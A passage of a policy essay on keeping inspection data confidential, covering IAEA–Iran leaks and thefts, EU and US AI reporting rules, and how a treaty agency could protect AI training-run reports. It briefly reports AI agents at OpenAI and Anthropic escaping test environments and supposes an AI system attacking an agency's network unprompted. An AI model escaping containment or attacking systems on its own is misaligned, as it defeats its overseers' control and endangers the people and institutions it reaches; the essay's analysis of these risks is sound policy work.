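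About a week later, the Associated Press (AP) published the contents of a draft in *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015). The source wouldn't let the AP keep a copy but let it transcribe every word. Under the draft, Iran would give the IAEA photographs and videos of agreed locations, and environmental samples from inside one building and from two points outside the complex. The work would use Iranian equipment that met the IAEA's specifications, and the IAEA's containers and seals. Afterwards, the Director General would visit as a guest of the Iranian government.

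The Associated Press reported that Iran would inspect its own site. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, called such statements a misrepresentation. He argued in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that the arrangement with Iran was technically sound and met the IAEA's usual standards. But he said he had a legal duty not to publish it, and that the same duty covered hundreds of arrangements with other members.

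The draft gives some support to both sides. It made the IAEA responsible for ensuring that the samples and pictures were authentic, so Iran would not have inspected itself without oversight. But a seal shows only that the container stayed closed, not where the dust inside came from. The American planners of 1981 had rejected footage filmed by plant staff for much the same reason. The IAEA may have had a good answer to that objection at Parchin, but Amano's duty of secrecy kept him from explaining it in detail.

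Two officials told the Associated Press that the draft matched the final agreement. Amano's statement neither confirmed nor disputed the wording. It isn't publicly known who showed the reporter the draft. That person could have worked for the IAEA, Iran or another government that had obtained a copy.

Iran protested the leak but didn't withdraw from the arrangement. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, demanded "utmost vigilance" in protecting confidential information, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. Amano and his deputy for safeguards went to Parchin on 20 September. In *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano (2015) called it the agency's first visit to that location.

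The leak exposed an inspection procedure rather than a trade secret, but such procedures can also be sensitive for companies. An arrangement for an enrichment plant, for example, might describe which equipment the operator may cover and which route inspectors take past it, and a competitor would learn where to look.

### IAEA papers in Iranian hands

In the most serious case, Iranian officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, wrote notes on them and discussed how to respond to the agency's questions, according to *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) in The Wall Street Journal. The article drew on papers that hadn't been public before, from a large archive of nuclear files that Israeli agents took from Iran in 2018.

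Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, then gave the papers to other news organisations. The Associated Press's *Israel says Iran spied on nuclear inspectors 2 decades ago* (2022) describes two purported Iranian intelligence memos. One, from 2004, came with 27 pages of classified IAEA documents to help officials prepare for an inspection of the Arak reactor. Its author wrote that Iran had obtained the documents "using intelligence methods". The other, from 2006, offered a translation of a highly confidential IAEA report about a suspected weapons project.

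The Associated Press couldn't immediately authenticate the papers. Israel released them while it was trying to stop the United States from reviving the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran's foreign minister had already dismissed the allegations as lies. Neither point shows that the papers are forgeries, but outsiders had only Israel's account of where they came from.

*Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) uses the papers to reconstruct how Iran tried to mislead inspectors about the Gchine uranium mine. Iran's defence ministry had built the mine for a secret weapons programme, but Iran wanted the IAEA to believe that its civilian atomic energy organisation had run the project. Iran needed a contractor for this story, but the company concerned had closed on 22 December 2001, so officials prepared a false record that it had closed on 8 June 2003.

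The deception worked for some time. In 2008, the IAEA judged that Iran's documents supported its explanation and were consistent with what the agency already knew. The agency partly reversed that view in 2015.

It is less clear that the stolen reports made the deception possible. One official wrote that the IAEA would ask about the company's closing date and that "we must hurry". He may have read this in an IAEA document or guessed it, since inspectors were bound to ask who had built a mine Iran had only just declared. Knowing the questions in advance would still have helped Iran decide which records to change first.

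Albright and Burkhard say that Ali Hosseini Tash, a general in the Revolutionary Guards, ordered the cover story. An official with almost the same name, presumably the same person, appears as Iran's signatory on the Parchin draft. If he had read the IAEA's internal papers, he would have had a considerable advantage in that negotiation.

### The IAEA's finding of 2025

The IAEA (2025) made its own accusation in a report to its Board on 31 May 2025, writing that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" the agency's highly confidential documents. It said that this raised serious concerns about Iran's cooperation and could undermine safeguards there. The report's single paragraph on the matter doesn't identify the documents, the date, the person who supplied them or the evidence.

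NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* quotes Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, as saying at a press conference on 9 June that the matter dated back "a few years" and that the agency could tell "with all clarity" that the documents were its own. When a reporter asked whether they were really Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed to the IAEA, Grossi said no and referred to documents from member states and the IAEA's own assessments.

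The finding may rest on the papers that Israel released in 2022, since Albright and Burkhard date the IAEA's receipt of the Iranian archive to 2018 or 2019. But "a few years ago" is an odd way to describe 2004, so Iran may have obtained more documents later. If all the thefts happened before 2007, the IAEA has had almost two decades to improve its security, but any recent theft would have happened despite the rules that protect its files today.

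In its reply of 3 June, Iran rejected the finding, called the paragraph slanderous, said the IAEA had presented no proof, and demanded a retraction. Its complaint about proof was reasonable, but the IAEA had an obvious reason to withhold its evidence, since publishing it could reveal which papers Iran had and how the agency found out.

The theft had little formal consequence. On 12 June, the Board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but for other failings, mainly not giving credible answers about undeclared nuclear material. The IAEA has no penalty for a state that steals its documents. It can report the theft to the Board, whose members may then act, but it still has to work with the government it has accused.

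The governments that gave the IAEA intelligence are also victims. If Iran read that material, it could have worked out who had informed on it and fixed the security gap. A government that loses a source this way may give the IAEA less intelligence next time. A company can't choose to share less, because its own government requires it to report.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran had its own complaints about where information went, and in its reply of 3 June it objected mainly to the information the IAEA received. Iran claimed that the agency's main assessments of four suspected sites came entirely from documents supplied by Israel, which it called its arch-enemy. The IAEA said that it had used all the information available, including its own samples and satellite images.

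In June 2025, Iranian media made a different charge, that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, several of whom were later killed. They said the evidence came from secret Israeli papers that Iran's intelligence ministry had obtained. If the IAEA did give Israel the names, that would be a far worse breach than any in the OPCW's history.

The public evidence doesn't establish that the IAEA gave Israel information. Grossi said that information Iran claimed to have seized "seems to refer" to the Soreq research centre, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. This suggests that Iran obtained something real from Israel, but it has no bearing on whether the IAEA gave Israel anything. Israel could have found the scientists' names in many other places, including the archive it took in 2018.

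The IAEA says it keeps all safeguards information confidential. In a joint statement with Iran in August 2020, it promised to take account of the country's security concerns and to protect such information under its usual rules. Outsiders can't check whether it has kept that promise, because the access records that might clear the agency are secret. A panel of experts with security clearances, drawn from countries outside the dispute, could examine those records, much as outsiders helped the OPCW investigate its Douma leak. Iran might not accept the panel's findings, though.

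Iran's right to reject inspectors helps to protect secrets, but Iran has also used it to apply pressure. According to the IAEA, Iran repeatedly removed experienced inspectors with little or no notice, mostly in response to other governments' positions on its nuclear programme. Iran replied that its safeguards agreement gives it this right, and that it couldn't be expected to trust inspectors from the three European states that had led the Board's action against it. It added that 125 inspectors still worked in the IAEA's office for Iran.

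The agency conceded that the removals were formally allowed. A state can remove an inspector without showing that the inspector is a risk to its secrets, so a government can use this right to act on a real suspicion it can't prove or, just as easily, to weaken inspections.

### Inspections since the attacks of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's resolution, and the United States joined the bombing later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Some access resumed, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant that contained no nuclear material. But Iran still refused to let them into the bombed enrichment sites or show them what had become of its highly enriched uranium.

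Iran told the IAEA in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", citing threats and "acts of aggression", according to Newsday. These reasons concern war rather than confidentiality. The accusations of spying probably made it easier for Iranian politicians to suspend cooperation, but the bombing alone would have been enough reason to do so, and nobody can separate the two effects. The dispute was still before the Board in June 2026, when the Director General sent the Board and the UN Security Council another report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

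Iran has reason to fear disclosure even without a leak or theft. If it told the IAEA exactly where the 440.9 kg was, and the Director General included the location in a Board report, the readers Iran most wants to exclude, American and Israeli officials, could lawfully read it because both countries are IAEA members.

This shows a limit of any confidentiality rule that exempts reports to member governments. The exemption lets the Board act on suspicions, but a state that expects an attack will think the reports help its attacker choose targets. Iran still has a legal duty to account for the material, and it gave the world good reasons to ask about it.

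The IAEA can reduce this risk for some kinds of data by leaving them in the inspected country. In September 2021, the IAEA and Iran agreed that inspectors could service their cameras and replace the storage cards, but the recordings would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides. Nobody could steal the recordings from Vienna, but IAEA analysts couldn't study them there either. They had to wait for Iran's agreement to find out whether the cameras had filmed anything suspicious.

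### The server theft of 2012

In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than a hundred nuclear experts who had worked with the IAEA and urged them to demand an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA said the details came from an old server it had already shut down, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, said he didn't believe the thieves had taken sensitive safeguards information.

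Many people suspected an Iranian link because Parastoo is a Persian name and the group's demand suited Iran. This is weak evidence, as anyone can choose a Persian name, and no government has been publicly held responsible. The leak mostly harmed the experts, because a published list could help someone send them convincing false messages or pressure them. This was a serious worry, since assassins had recently killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

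The theft also shows that old data can remain a risk after an organisation stops using it. The IAEA had retired the server, but the information was still worth stealing. A fuel plant's ten-year-old accounts also remain a risk if the plant still uses the same process.

The threat has probably grown since then. In its 2025 report on safeguards, the IAEA described a rise in criminal and targeted attempts to break into its systems. It had just finished a large project to detect and respond to attacks on its internet-facing network, and it was replacing the system that controls entry to its safeguards offices. Both steps are sensible. The attempted intrusion at the OPCW in 2018 suggests that attackers may also come to the building in person.

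### What political leaks mean for companies

Public accounts of the Iranian cases and the 2012 theft don't mention the loss of a company's trade secret, but this doesn't show that no company has ever lost one through safeguards. The IAEA's 2025 account of its information security doesn't state how many intrusions succeeded or whether any company was harmed. The agency also has no public body like the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, where an absence of cases would be at least weak evidence that companies hadn't lost secrets.

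Companies' secrets are less likely to leak than Board reports, which leak constantly. Diplomats show reporters the size of Iran's stockpile to get press coverage, and few newspapers would print a Japanese plant's scrap rate. Fewer people may also have access to company data. If only ten analysts can open the plant's accounts, and each has the same 1% chance of leaking them that the earlier example gave each government, the chance of a leak falls from 84% to about 10%. Ten analysts are also much easier to investigate than 180 governments.

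The theft of internal papers is more worrying. Whoever obtained the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran's behalf had access to information that the agency meant to keep from every government under inspection. That person might also have been able to reach commercial data, depending on how strictly the agency separated its files. The public evidence doesn't show whether they could, and a company can't ask to see the access records.

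Companies should worry even more about how long the theft stayed hidden and how it was discovered. If the papers are genuine, Iran was reading confidential IAEA reports by 2004. Israel found the evidence in 2018 only because it stole Iran's files, and the public learned of it in 2022. Iran had good reason to keep quiet while the documents were useful, and a commercial thief would too. If a state-owned fuel company had obtained the Japanese plant's accounts in 2004 and used them to improve its own process, probably nobody would have raided its archive, and by 2022 the improvement would have looked like ordinary engineering.

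A company can infer little about its risk from the lack of a known commercial leak, and not much more from the many political leaks. It has more control over how much of its data reaches the IAEA. It can ask to keep its drawings at the plant, but for its monthly accounts it depends on few people having access and on the agency being able to detect when anyone else has read them.

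## What a training-run report would reveal

No international body receives reports from AI developers comparable to a nuclear plant's monthly accounts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes developers' voluntary answers about how they manage risk, but those answers don't describe individual training runs. In the US, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations (individual calculations), and owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

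The closest thing today is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces against the developers of large models.

### What developers must tell the Commission

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The Commission can therefore receive the notice before training has finished.

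The notice only has to include what is necessary to show that the model meets the condition. A developer whose run used thirty times the 10^25 threshold could probably show this without giving the exact total. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but it has to respect trade secrets.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the EU AI Act requires developers to record the details in separate technical documentation and keep it up to date. They have to share it only if the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, or national authorities request it. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which include the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the type and origin of the data, the computation used and the training time. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on.

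### How European law protects the answers

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The version from before the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, also requires authorities to secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. The OPCW's rules don't require deletion. That version of Article 78, also reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 78 AI Act*, lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. An international agency may not count as such a regulator, so the EU might need a new legal basis to send it reports.

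A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) makes the opposite criticism of Article 78. It argues that regulators must meet a very high threshold of strict necessity, while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming confidentiality. But the phrase "strictly necessary" in Article 78 limits what authorities may request, rather than what they may disclose. Article 53 also expects developers to hand over trade secrets, which the authorities must then protect. A company could still cite the word "strictly" to dispute each question.

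The European Commission can look at much more than documents. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows evaluators to receive access to source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines that host the model. This may include every level of access that the developer's own employees have. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the trade association CCIA Europe objected to a draft and wanted evaluators to prefer access through the interface that ordinary customers use, because deeper access could expose "extremely sensitive proprietary information and trade secrets". The final text keeps the deeper access but requires it to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

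The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that could track the evaluators. This stops the developer from learning what the evaluators are testing, but it removes a record that could help trace a leak.

If the Commission brings a case against one developer, the case file may contain another developer's secrets. As a rule, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted documents. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the accused company or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it.

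A developer harmed by a leak would also have a better claim against the EU than a chemical company has against the OPCW, because the EU's founding treaties make it liable for damage that its staff cause in their duties. The European Court of Justice applied that rule in 1985, after the Commission let the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche work out which employee had informed on it. The Court made the Commission pay for only half of the employee's loss because he had been careless too.

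### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which is probably too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

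It also isn't clear that the requests were binding. Mondaq says they were, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, for some AI systems a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it answers falsely. It is less certain whether the same is true for general-purpose models.

One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Another went to some of the most advanced developers. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the second set covered the physical and computer security of their models, including how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing one. These are reasonable questions, but a file of the answers would help someone trying to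 steal a model.

The companies replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). An agency that relied on training-run reports would also struggle to detect anything the developer hadn't noticed.

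Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that it could still apply if an escaped model affected the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A treaty on training runs would have to settle this question, because training happens before a model can be sold.

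### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new model, but not to report their chips, sites or exact amount of computation. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* says they may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must explain the redactions and keep the full records for five years. Normally every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

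They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if somebody's life is in danger. The public can't obtain these reports under California's records law. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A developer therefore can't easily predict how many people will read one.

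New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also focuses on safety plans and on incidents, which large developers will have to report within 72 hours. So neither state would collect the figures an agency would need to check the size of a training run.

### What developers publish and withhold

Developers used to publish more about their training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave many test results but withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety as reasons. Leading developers now publish long "system cards" about their models' abilities and risks, but rarely the numbers OpenAI left out.

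Meta published these figures for Llama 3 in 2024. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using up to 16,384 chips and 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta was giving away the weights, so it had much less to protect than companies that keep theirs secret.

Companies that sell access to their models have good reason to be more careful. The lawyer Maienza notes in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that an AI system's competitive edge often comes from how the developer trained it, so developers rely on trade secrets as well as patents.

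### Who would want each field

A report on a training run might contain nine fields. The periods in this table are rough estimates because too few such reports have leaked to measure them.

| Field | Who would profit | How long it stays useful | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rivals and investors, if the project is secret | Until the company announces the model | Commercial, unless the run is for the military |
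| Site | Thieves, saboteurs and hostile governments | As long as the data centre operates | Security |
| Chips | Rivals, chip sellers and foreign intelligence services | One to three years | Both |
| Dates | Rivals planning a launch, investors, and thieves waiting for finished weights | Until release | Both |
| Total computation | Rivals and foreign governments | One or two years | Mostly commercial |
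| Data | Rivals, copyright owners, and anyone who wants to plant harmful text in the sources | Several years | Both |
| Architecture | Rivals, and thieves who want to run stolen weights | One to three years | Mostly commercial |
| Training method | Rivals and governments trying to catch up | Until others discover it, perhaps within months | Both |
| Test results | Rivals, and attackers looking for weaknesses | Until the developer fixes the weakness or retires the model | Both |

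The training method is probably the most valuable field in the report, because a rival could use it without stealing anything else. Even a method that didn't work would be useful to know about, since a rival could avoid spending, say, $400 million on the same mistake.

The site is different, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph it, and power companies and local planners know about it. A report would do more harm if it said which building held the weights of an unreleased model, or included a floor plan.

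Test results can be harmless or very dangerous to disclose, depending on their detail. A rival would learn little from a statement that a model passed a safety test. But an attacker could immediately use a record of the exact instructions that made a model help with a cyberattack, and a hostile government could use a high score on a cyberattack test to identify a model worth stealing.

### Working out the missing number

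Some fields reveal others. The total computation of a run is:

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training uses. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another. If a developer runs 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the total is about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

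Anyone who knows all but one of these terms can calculate the last. The chip's peak speed is normally public, so a rival that learned the number of chips, the dates and the total computation could calculate the 40% utilisation, even though the report didn't include it.

Utilisation, like a centrifuge's output, measures how good a company's engineering is. A rival with 32% utilisation would need 125,000 chips to do the same work in 90 days. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run, the rival would pay $540 million and the developer $432 million. The rival would learn that it could save up to $108 million on a run of this size, and that another company had already done it.

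A rival can learn a lot without knowing every figure. If it knew the start date, the number of chips and the planned computation, and guessed that utilisation was between 35% and 45%, it could work out, for example, that training would take 80 to 103 days. It could then bring its own launch forward to come out first.

The total can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For Llama 3, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the published figure. If the imaginary developer reported its 3.1 × 10^26 operations and 30 trillion tokens, a rival could estimate that the model had about 1.7 trillion parameters. If the model used only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate would cover only those, but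 it would still help the rival judge how much the developer spends on serving each customer.

Somebody who learned a site's power use could also estimate its number of chips without seeing the report. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a site that uses 140 megawatts has about 100,000 chips.

### How wide a band has to be

The OPCW uses tonnage ranges to conceal some chemical plants' exact output, and a similar range could conceal the exact amount of computation in a training run. If the report gave only a range of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a rival who knew the run's chips and dates could conclude that utilisation was at least 13%, which the rival would have assumed anyway.

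A narrower band might reveal the secret. If the lower end were 3 × 10^26, the rival would know that utilisation was at least 39%, close to the true figure. If the number of chips and the dates had already leaked, the developer could also undo the protection by announcing the total computation at the model's launch. Reporting two of the terms as bands would be safer, because one announcement wouldn't then reveal the rest.

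But bands also make cheating harder to detect. Suppose the developer reached 50% utilisation but reported 40%. It could use the difference for a second, secret run of almost 8 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Understating what a centrifuge can do works the same way. Inspectors would need exact figures to catch this, so somebody has to keep them where inspectors can read them.

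### Why totals don't hide a small group

Publishing a total instead of each developer's figure can still reveal the individual figures when only a few companies can afford large runs. If an agency published a total of 5.0 × 10^26 operations for two developers, the one that had used 3.1 × 10^26 could subtract its own figure and find that the other had used 1.9 × 10^26.

A third reporter doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the three figures were 3.1, 1.8 and 0.1 × 10^26. The second developer could subtract its 1.8 from the total of 5.0 and estimate the largest figure at 3.2, only about 3% too high. Statistical offices have long had this problem in industries dominated by one or two firms. Many of them withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely, however many firms have reported.

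Rounding helps somewhat. If the agency rounded the first total to the nearest 10^26, the larger developer would know only that its rival had used between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^26. But repeated publication can also reveal a company's figure. If the agency published an exact total of 9.0 × 10^26 and then corrected it to 10.2 × 10^26 after a late report, anyone who knew which company was late could work out that its run had used 1.2 × 10^26.

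Many countries have at most one developer that trains models of this size. Where there is only one, a national total would reveal that developer's figures, just as it does for a country's only phosgene plant.

### What could stay out of the report

How much an agency needs to know depends on what it has to verify. If states had agreed only to report training runs above a certain size, the agency would need to know who was responsible for each run, where to send inspectors, and whether the run was above that size.

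A company could report the number of chips and the total computation in wide bands, and the dates by quarter. One band would have to end exactly at the treaty's limit, or the agency couldn't tell which side of the limit a run was on. The agency would need the site's address but not its floor plan.

The exact utilisation, the machine logs and the architecture could stay with the developer, as sensitive nuclear drawings can stay at a plant under the IAEA's model agreement. Inspectors could read them on site and check that the chips' total work matched the declared runs. The architecture would give them the second way to calculate the total. If the treaty covered dangerous abilities, detailed test records could also stay with the developer, with only the overall results in the report.

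The agency may not need the training data or the training method. European regulators want to know about data partly so that copyright owners can enforce their rights, but that reason doesn't apply to an arms control body. The token count is enough for the calculation, and inspectors could read it on site.

The case for leaving the training method out of reports is weaker. If developers find ways to build more capable models with less computation, a run below the limit could produce a dangerous model, and an agency that knew nothing about training methods might not realise that the limit was now too high. It could learn about general progress from published research and its own tests of released models, but both could be months behind the leading developers' secret work.

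## Rules for an agency that holds training-run reports

Even a short report would give an agency figures that rival developers and governments want, so the agency would need rules on who may read them, how long to protect them and who pays if they leak. Researchers have proposed several such agencies, but they describe how to catch cheats in much more detail than how to protect what the agency learns.

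### What the published proposals promise

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements, including the IAEA, the OPCW and the START treaties on nuclear arsenals. It concludes that agreements have to balance transparency against privacy, and that states will accept more intrusive checks if they think AI is more dangerous. These conclusions are probably right, but a treaty's drafters can't work out from them who should read a report. The case studies cover the powers and governance of the OPCW and the IAEA but not their confidentiality rules.

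In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. One counterpart is a hardware inventory report, which would list the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a data centre. Companies would file it privately, and Krawec thinks they might be more willing to take part if it stayed confidential. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

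The most detailed terms are in the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would check compliance.

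Before a training run, a state would file a report containing all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. The technical body's staff would have supervised access to this material, with logs suited to the data's sensitivity, and could read it at the developer's site. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

These are good protections, but other articles weaken them. The technical body can demand copies of the model during and after training, so the most valuable file might leave the site anyway. The body must also pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Another article denies governments access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, which seems to conflict with that duty. The body's head can also give details to governments or the public to reduce the chance of human extinction.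 That exception makes sense given the treaty's purpose, but the draft gives the developer no chance to object first.

The draft requires precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets", much as the IAEA's model agreement does. It sets no classification levels or expiry dates, and it gives companies no compensation or right of complaint. These provisions may be missing because the draft is unfinished. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

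The draft also limits monitored runs to techniques on an approved list, so the reports would contain few secret methods and be less useful to a thief. But a company would presumably have to describe a new technique to get it onto the list, and if every member could read the list, the technique would no longer be secret. A treaty that required reports but didn't restrict techniques would leave companies free to invent methods, so its agency would have more valuable secrets to guard.

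Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check large training runs without exposing models, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, describes six largely independent approaches, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. They warn that verification could itself compromise secrets and concentrate information and power, and that many of the tools don't exist yet. They leave open which organisation should do the checking.

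### Why the older rules won't fit

The number of companies that report depends on how many operations a training run must use before a treaty requires a report. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, a common type in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. That would cost about $5,600 at $2 an hour per chip, so a limit of 10^22 would require many universities and small companies to report. At a limit of 10^26, perhaps a dozen developers would have to report, and replacing their names with codes would not hide so few. Companies would be harder to identify under a lower limit, but the agency would have far more files to protect.

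AI secrets also lose their value much faster than chemical ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a Chinese developer that stole a new American method might gain about seven months. An OPCW investigation can run for three months before a progress report is due, and that would be almost half of the secret's useful life.

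Governments have backed chemical and nuclear companies too, but many now treat AI as important to both their economies and their armed forces. The United States and China have the strongest AI developers, and a treaty could achieve little without those two countries. They would also have the most to gain from the agency's files.

The agency would also face AI systems as a new kind of intruder. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level of cyber risk under its own safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also measured rapid growth in AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In 2018, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian officers beside the OPCW's headquarters, but an AI system could probe the agency's network continuously from anywhere.

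A developer that files reports might own such a system. The system might attack without the developer ordering it to, since AI agents have already escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency should therefore keep reports on computers with no outside connection and avoid collecting exact figures that it can check elsewhere.

### Who reads the reports

If all members could read the reports, as the wide reading of the OPCW's rules allows, no government would have to trust the agency's calculations. But any government could pass a company's figures to a domestic competitor. Membership can help a government spy. Wasil and colleagues report that some people see Russia's membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, as a chance to gather intelligence.

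The reported figures would be safer if members received only the agency's conclusions, as IAEA members mostly do. But neither the United States nor China is likely to accept an agency's assurance that the other has no secret project.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this by giving those two governments access to everything. This is realistic about power, but it would put a French developer at a disadvantage. The governments of its strongest competitors could see its code and data, while France would have no equal right to see those competitors' code and data.

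The agency would do better to send all members the conclusions and the share of planned checks that inspectors completed. A government with specific doubts about a run could send two security-cleared experts to read the file at the agency. They couldn't make copies, and the developer could object to an expert with ties to a competitor. The experts might still remember a number, but they couldn't memorise a large body of code.

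The agency also needs a rule for governments that leave the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long. Scher and colleagues require twelve months. A government could use either notice period to read its rivals' files, so its access to reports should end on the day it gives notice. Its duty to keep secrets should continue after it leaves.

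### Who classifies them, and for how long

The OPCW lets each state classify the information it supplies. This works for military risks that the company may not know about, but less well for commercial risks.

A treaty could set a default confidentiality level for each field in the report. The developer could ask an independent reviewer for a higher level but would have to give reasons, as American nuclear companies do when they ask to keep a drawing from the IAEA. The reviewer would have to decide within 14 days, and the higher level would apply in the meantime. The government could also raise a level for national security reasons. Companies would be tempted to ask for the highest level for everything, but with a dozen companies reporting, a reviewer could refuse weak requests fairly quickly.

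No classification should restrict what inspectors may check. It should determine how they handle the information and who else may read it.

Most of the fields could lose their protection automatically after three years, when few rivals would still want them. But several old reports together might show how quickly a developer improves, or the developer might still be selling the model, so it should be able to ask for an extension.

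The agency can't simply delete old records, though, because inspectors will want the original if a whistleblower reveals in 2031 that a report from 2028 was false. The developer could keep the detailed records for ten years, while the agency kept only a digital fingerprint, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A thief might guess the contents of a simple file and test each guess against the code, so the developer should add a long random number to the file before calculating the code.

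### What stays with the developer

Keeping logs and code on site protects them from theft at the agency, but it also gives the developer's government a way to obstruct inspectors. The IAEA had this problem when its camera recordings stayed in Iran. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can refuse to approve a training run if its staff don't get enough access. This gives it leverage before training, but much less afterwards, when the developer already has the model. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would help with checks after training.

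They also suggest that inspectors read the logs of measuring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. The owner could open a random sample of the devices to check that they don't record more than they should. For code and data, both sides could guard a small group of trusted computers that would rerun parts of the training and report only whether the results matched. This might eventually let inspectors check a model without seeing it.

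Some secrets, such as how efficiently a developer uses its chips, are harder for inspectors to avoid learning. One of Baker and colleagues' methods is meant to check a run without this information. Inspectors assume high utilisation, calculate how many chip-hours the declared work would need, and compare this with the hours the chips ran.

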